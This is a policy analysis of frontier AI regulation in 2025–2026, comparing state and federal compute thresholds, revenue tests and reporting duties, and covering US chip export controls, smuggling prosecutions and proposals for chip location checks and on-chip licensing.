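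Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that copies most of California's definitions. The new article has no distillation clause. Some commentary written before the amendments is misleading on this point, including an early 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq that expected the clause to survive.

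The loss is smaller than it looks because the clause would mainly have extended the obligations of developers who were already covered to cheaper models. Under the original test, a laboratory that only distilled other companies' models would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing before the law covered it, and much of the reason to distill is to avoid such spending.

New York still differs from California in a few ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their significant owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it at least every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. The office can write further rules on reporting. New York defines a "person"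 to include a group of persons acting in concert, which should make it harder for several firms to stay below the threshold by sharing a training run.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a close match to the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance and must publish a redacted copy of the report, as National Law Review explains.

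More states may join them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The federal bill's spending test

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by revenue and spending together. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft that used the states' test of $500 million in revenue, according to a second Mondaq article. They had replaced that draft by July.

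The US House bill counts a developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It counts a developer as *very large* if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The bill applies these thresholds on the first day of every month, whereas California applies its own once a year, to the previous calendar year.

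The two tests can classify the same company differently. A research laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would be large under the federal bill but fall in California's lower tier. A supermarket chain with $30 billion in annual sales that spends $600 million on AI and trains one model just above 10^26 would be large in California but not under the federal bill. The federal test does better here if the aim is to find the companies building the most powerful models. Republican Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that tying coverage to investment in AI research would leave smaller companies free to build, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

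The bill also defines incidents more broadly. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, would have to be reported within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Lowering them to cover smaller models that became dangerous would take an act of Congress.

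| Law | Compute threshold | Money test for higher tiers | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 as a guide to general-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | None | All general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025 |
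| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: framework, quarterly summaries on internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, quarterly summaries, disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
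| Illinois act | Closely modelled on California's | Over $500 million in revenue last year | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: disclosure statement, framework, annual audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, annual audit, disclosure statement. Very large: assessment at least every six months | For large developers, one year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |

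### A large laboratory

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory earned $9 billion last year, and over the last three years it earned $15 billion and spent $20 billion on AI.

In Europe, the developer must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It has almost no chance of rebutting the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, because the model is one of those that define them. In California, it must publish a framework and a full transparency report, and submit quarterly summaries. New York will require nearly the same, along with a disclosure statement, and Illinois will also require an audit from 2028.

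These duties overlap so much that one set of documents could satisfy most of them. A laboratory that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting the 15 days California allows. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. For a company this size, the strictest state rule on each point may in effect become the national rule.

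The FRONTIER Act would classify the laboratory as very large and require it to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, which would assess at least every six months whether the company's precautions were adequate. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" exempts state laws already enacted.

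### A start-up at 5 × 10^25 FLOP

A start-up has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It earned $30 million last year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years.

This is five times the EU's threshold and half the American one. If the start-up offers the model in Europe, it has the same kinds of duties as the large laboratory, because the EU has no revenue test. It can try to rebut the presumption, and it has a reasonable case if tests show that its model is far behind the leading ones. In California and New York it has no duties under these laws, so it doesn't have to publish a report or tell the state if someone steals the weights. Illinois would presumably treat it the same way, and so would the FRONTIER Act.

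If the start-up used more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning on the same model, its total would cross the 10^26 line. It would still be in the lowest tier of each American law, because its revenue is far below $500 million and its $400 million of spending is below the federal bill's $1 billion threshold. It would have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents.

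### A firm that fine-tunes an open model

The last firm downloads an open model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It fine-tunes the model with 10^24 FLOP of its own and sells access to the result.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute, or 10^26 FLOP. It has used a hundredth of that, so it has no obligations as a model provider in the EU. Other parts of the AI Act may still apply to the product it builds, for example if the product screens job applicants.

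California's law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But the firm that fine-tuned it isn't a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The original developer owes duties for the version it released, but nobody has to report on the changes. New York's definition has the same wording and leaves the same gap.

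The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and computing from the original training run counts toward that threshold. A strict regulator could argue that the fine-tuner has trained such a model, though Congress probably meant to leave the firm out. A clause specifying whose computing counts would settle this.

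SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill would not have covered this firm's model either, since the firm used a thirtieth of that amount. A compute threshold for fine-tuning can cover firms that substantially extend a model's training, but it misses those that make a small but dangerous change.

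### Duties without a ceiling

None of these laws limits what a model may be able to do, how much computing a developer may use to train it, or how many copies may run. If the large laboratory does everything in the table, these laws allow it to train its next model with 10^28 FLOP and run ten million instances of it. The EU comes closest to counting copies, because its criteria for designating a model include the number of users, but designation only adds duties and does not limit that number.

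The laws also leave the content of most safety measures to the developer. SB 53 sets no particular standards, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the independent assessor would evaluate whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor could recommend a limit on running copies of the model. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, but the bill does not expressly require it to adopt the recommendation.

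Governments have some powers to stop a particular model, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. New York and Illinois will bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the developer can lift that bar just by filing the statement and paying its fees.

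SB 53 could still turn a company's own promise into an enforceable cap. Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it will run no more than 100,000 instances of a new model until outside testers finish their work. The law requires the developer to comply with its framework, so California's attorney general could sue if it ran 200,000 before then. But the developer could drop the promise if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

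A developer that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes vaguely. New York's wording slightly offsets this incentive to be vague, because it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter in the framework, while California's requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

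## Measuring training compute and keeping the line in the right place

The duties in these laws depend on training compute, which each developer calculates for itself. Developers can reasonably disagree about which computation to count, and the total is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was when legislators chose their thresholds.

### Working out the number

The usual method starts from the equipment:

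training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The speed is the chip's rated maximum in FLOP/s. *Utilisation* is the average share of that maximum that the chip achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Each chip has a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

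20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over half of California's 10^26. If the laboratory spends another 90 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips and utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, and California's law applies.

Reinforcement learning often leaves chips less busy, because the model has to write out many answers before it can learn from them. At 25% utilisation, the second run would add only 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total of 9.3 × 10^25 would stay below California's line. The laboratory would cross the line only if utilisation in the second run exceeded about 29%. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but not the utilisation could not tell whether the law applied.

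A second method estimates compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations for each *parameter* (one of the numbers in the weights) and each token of text. Two of the six process the text and four work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 600 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should include only those. A regulator that received both estimates could check one against the other.

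### What belongs in the count

Neither formula specifies which work to include. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes several cases where this is unclear.

Developers often use one model to generate training text, called synthetic data, for another. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a laboratory has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on training, and 2 trillion tokens of the training text came from a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. Generating those tokens took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 8.4 × 10^25. If the laboratory generated ten times as much text as it kept, generation took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total is 1.2 × 10^26.

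Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, counts synthetic data generation toward training compute but doesn't mention discarded answers. California's SB 53 mentions only the original training run and later modifications, so a developer could argue that generating data is neither.

Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy. If the run in the first example fails on day 60 and restarts from a copy saved on day 50, the laboratory uses 100 days of computing to make 90 days of progress, and the extra ten days add about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither Recital 111 nor SB 53 mentions restarts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about a new training technique that turns out to add nothing. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which arguably includes a failed experiment, since the developer meant it to help.

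Future models may learn continually after release. If the law counted all the computing used to run such a model, almost any popular one would eventually cross the compute threshold. Recital 111 covers only work done before deployment, so as worded it wouldn't count later learning. SB 53 has no such cut-off, and a large enough update to the weights could be a "material modification", whose computing does count. Neither text includes a method for separating computing used for learning from computing used for answering when a model does both at once.

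A model above the line might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the line. SB 53 wouldn't cover the new model, because training from scratch isn't a modification of the old one. In Europe, the Commission can partly address this by designating a model below its threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed restricting the activity itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait. A waiting period would slow the process without anyone having to decide how much of the old model's computing to count toward the new one.

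Developers have an incentive to answer the counting questions in whatever way keeps them below the line. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, compare this to American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and many people split large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that auditing training runs to stop developers from avoiding the line would place a heavy burden on both regulators and developers and do little for safety. They also warn that officials in California, New York and Illinois, which have nearly identical laws, could answer the counting questions differently and each reach a different total for the same model.

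### How well the count tracks ability

Legislators chose training compute because, for a given type of model, it had correlated with ability. New and dangerous abilities would therefore probably appear first in the largest models. But no research had found that models above 10^26 FLOP were especially likely to be dangerous. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 saw that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

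OpenAI released its next major model, o1, in September 2024, and it didn't fit the pattern. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it did much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many leading models in the same subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects.

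Reasoning models also improve on many tasks when given longer to think. If a model that uses a trillion parameters per token writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, answering takes about 2 × 10^17 operations instead of 2 × 10^15. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, so a training compute threshold doesn't reflect the difference.

When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard assumption was that pre-training used about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pre-training, two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

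Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train it and, in Europe, the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers. It leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, even though much of the distilled model's ability comes from that training.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer could come close to the leaders while staying under both lines. It reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning model. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilisation, the training run used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's line of 10^25. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but even twice as much compute would have been below the EU's line.

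Compute thresholds have begun to cover models well behind the most advanced ones. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, 2025). In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The 10^25 threshold is therefore too low to single out the most advanced models, and it still misses some capable ones.

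### The case for a first filter and the case against it

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended using training compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model would then determine what precautions it needs. They didn't claim that compute measures danger precisely. They chose it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with cost, so small developers usually stay below the line.

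Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that compute thresholds, as governments were then writing them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed to smaller models that had outperformed larger ones through better data and training methods. Techniques applied after pre-training, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, could also greatly improve its abilities with very little training compute. If governments kept using thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to change as the field did and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

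Reasoning models appeared within months of Hooker's paper and support her claim about individual models. A law that uses training compute to rank models by danger would put o1-mini below many weaker models.

Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better. The most capable models still tend to come from companies that train very large ones. A filter meant to find developers would have found OpenAI, the maker of o1-mini, because it had also trained GPT-4. DeepSeek is the main exception. A filter that misses one such company can still be useful if someone has the power to add the company by hand, as the Commission does.

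Training compute thresholds were supposed to pick out models for closer examination, but legislators have mostly left out that second step. California, New York and Illinois use the developer's revenue as the second test instead. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford the paperwork, but it is poor evidence of whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

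In autumn 2026 the debate over where to set the compute threshold reached Congress. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to those with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets the same two conditions. When news of the company's draft bill broke on 16 October, a spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA.

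The next day David Sacks asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay calling for federal legislation. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. He also said that a start-up which fine-tuned an open model of 10^25 FLOP would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime", according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자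 죽이기?*. He called this obvious "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules to hurt its competitors.

Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025 over Anthropic's support for SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

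Anthropic's most detailed reply in 2026 came from Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, a few days after the draft leaked. The newsletter thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino defended the bill's "risk threshold" and said it came directly from California law, but he meant the size of harm that would justify halting a model. The compute line wasn't among the four main criticisms of the draft that he listed.

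The June framework has the best answer to Sacks. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model would not come under the rules unless it also earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. Because these conditions keep small companies out, the compute line can be low enough to cover the smaller models of very large companies, such as a distilled model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which a line of 10^26 would miss.

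Sacks's objection is much stronger if the bill drops those conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, describes them as part of the framework but does not attribute them to the bill. If the bill covers every developer above 10^25 FLOP, it would cover the start-up at 5 × 10^25 that has no duties under California's law.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The rules would cover Anthropic with the line at either 10^25 or 10^27, so the lower line burdens its smaller competitors more than Anthropic itself. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain from a higher line.

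Safety advocates attacked the draft for different reasons. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad" in a post collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. In the same piece, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed that the draft gives the government almost no power to write further rules. Hashim (2026) similarly complains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, with state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stronger. A compute line that was wrong when the bill passed, or became wrong a year later, would probably stay wrong for some time.

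### Which way the line should move

Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because "frontier" has two meanings. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A compute threshold meant to track the cutting edge has to rise as developers build larger models, while one meant to track a fixed level of risk has to fall because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

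Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold each year, while the computing needed to match a given model falls to a third. If legislators set the line level with the largest run, at 10^25 FLOP, the two figures move apart as follows:

| Years later | Largest training run | Computing needed to match the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
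| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the right line for one purpose is about 1,700 times as high as the right line for the other. Sacks's question about whether 10^25 is still the frontier concerns the second column. Anthropic concedes the problem in the third column, noting in its framework that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

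*Raising the line* is the simplest fix, and it answers the objection that the rules burden companies far from the cutting edge. But it also exempts capable models. At a line of 10^27 FLOP, the laboratory in the first example would have no obligations for its model at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, however much it earned. A cost test raises the line automatically as computing gets cheaper. California's legislature added one to SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if the computing to train it cost at least $100 million. The laboratory's first run takes 43.2 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that run costs about $86 million and the two runs together cost about $173 million. If the price halved, the two runs would cost about $86 million and the model would no longer be covered, though it would be just as capable.

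Indexing the line to the largest training run keeps the number of models it covers roughly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a line set at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. But each developer's duties would then depend on what its rivals do. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a line at a tenth of it is 10^26. If a competitor then completes a run of 5 × 10^27, the line moves to 5 × 10^26, and a laboratory whose model was just above the old line loses its duties while still selling the same model. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

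Adding capability tests comes closest to measuring the danger directly. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed outside testers would run the mandatory tests. But a developer can only test a model it has already built, and the results depend on how long the model is allowed to think and which tools it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that much of the value of regulation lies in gathering evidence before dangerous abilities are obvious, and a law that applies only after a failed test would start late.

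These repairs work better together. Toner and Fist describe two ways to combine them. A law can set a high compute line and use other criteria to cover some models below it, or set a low line and exempt harmless models. The low line works better as a filter, provided the first duties are cheap. A developer above 10^25 FLOP might have to notify the regulator and let an outside tester examine the model. Only a worrying result would trigger expensive duties, such as audits and tight security. If the tester found nothing worrying, the start-up at 5 × 10^25 would pay for one round of testing instead of a permanent compliance department.

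Someone also needs the power to change the method when it stops working. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already allows some of this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators alongside the compute threshold.

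## Controlling who holds the chips

Outsiders can't easily check the training compute that a developer reports. Chips are easier to count, because somebody has to make, ship, house and power them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, explains why hardware appeals to people drafting rules. Large training runs need buildings and power that others can detect, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and computing comes in units that anyone can add up. Supply is also concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories making chips finer than the 14-nanometre scale in 2023.

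Copying a model doesn't defeat a limit on chips. Suppose one chip can run 20 instances at a useful speed. Someone with 1,000 chips can run 20,000 instances at once, and opening new accounts, renaming the model or stealing another set of weights doesn't raise that total. In the earlier estimate of the cost of evasion, an extra agent cost 10 cents. An extra chip costs about $35,000, going by an order that US prosecutors describe in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The order was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips at about $7.6 million, and the estimate assumes the usual eight chips per server.

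Governments control which buyers may hold advanced chips, but they don't limit how many a permitted buyer may have.

### The American export rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the rules to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever they operate. BIS restated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

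Policy has changed direction several times since January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also controlled some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The replacement took 18 months.

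Meanwhile, the government loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards on who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia could sell the H200 and the weaker H20 to vetted Chinese firms, with a 25% levy on eligible chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed barred.

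The government tightened the rules again on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The BIS rule also covers chips for foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

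Nvidia had already stopped selling to China by then. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips there, after $2.4 billion of sales in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company was under pressure over Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore that authorities suspect of passing chips on to China. The law still allows some H200 sales to China under licence.

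Officials made these changes and other officials can undo them, so some members of Congress want to put the controls into statute. The November rule includes an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* connects the note to a dispute in which the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of holding up tighter controls.

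### Smuggling cases and what their figures measure

The largest prosecution concerns servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. NDTV Profit's *Super Micro Contractor Pleads Guilty In $2.5 Billion AI Chip Diversion Case* reports that one of them, a contractor and broker, pleaded guilty in October. According to the indictment, he arranged for dummy servers to replace the missing ones and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect them. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

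On 1 October the owner of a small California computer company was charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers between 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors allege that he first sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, shipments to which didn't then require licences, and that false paperwork hid the final destination. The November rule formally closes that route. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan also indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips.

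Each figure is the value prosecutors put on the goods in one alleged scheme. At the price in the California order, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s and $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000. The second number is probably too high, because some of those servers held newer, more expensive chips. Even so, 71,000 H100s in one place, running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, would perform nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model.

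If the allegations are true, adding up court cases gives a minimum for smuggling, since it leaves out schemes that nobody caught. Customs records can show chips passing through countries that have little use for them. A study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which are signs that developers trained them on barred Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled them or rented them abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant", but a single alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion makes that harder to believe.

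Some chips also move without being hidden in shipments. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Export rules apply mainly when chips leave the country, so a seller inside the United States may see only an ordinary domestic order.

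### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Paperwork and serial numbers can be faked, as the dummy servers showed, but no signal can travel faster than light. A *delay-based location check* uses this limit. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

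Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

A chip that answers a landmark in 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km of it, and probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If its owner claimed it was in Singapore, they couldn't produce a 10-millisecond reply to support the claim.

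Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, faster than signals in ordinary fibre. A cautious inspector would use that speed, which widens the circle to 1,500 km. A single circle that size can't show whether a chip is in northern Thailand or southern China, so the inspector needs several landmarks and has to see where their circles overlap.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, as long as no one has extracted its secret key. Anyone who had the key could answer from a computer next to the landmark. A slow reply might mean a smuggled chip or a congested network, and no reply might mean that someone has unplugged the chip, so it makes more sense for a failed check to start an inquiry than to shut the chip down automatically.

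*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises work by Brass and Aarne, who estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the replies.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some check of this kind compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The options include location signals and periodic inspections at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose which to require, so it could carry out the act without requiring any chip to report its location.

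Rehman, who notes that she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro case suggests this worry is reasonable.

Chip makers' public and private statements about whether the technology is ready seem to conflict. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions. Nvidia does have a product called Fleet Intelligence, which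 the magazine had asked about in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The company hasn't publicly confirmed that it could meet the bill's requirements.

In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put this bill and two others in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The three measures weren't yet law.

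### Meters and licences inside the chip

Location checks show where a chip is. *On-chip metering* would count the operations a chip performs, and *on-chip licensing* would make it stop or slow down unless it regularly received permission. Together, metering and licensing could make it possible to cap how much each holder computes, as well as control who holds the chips.

One design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. A regulator tops up the allowance by sending a signed licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block disables that logic and the chip stops working. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions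 whether blocks this small have room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

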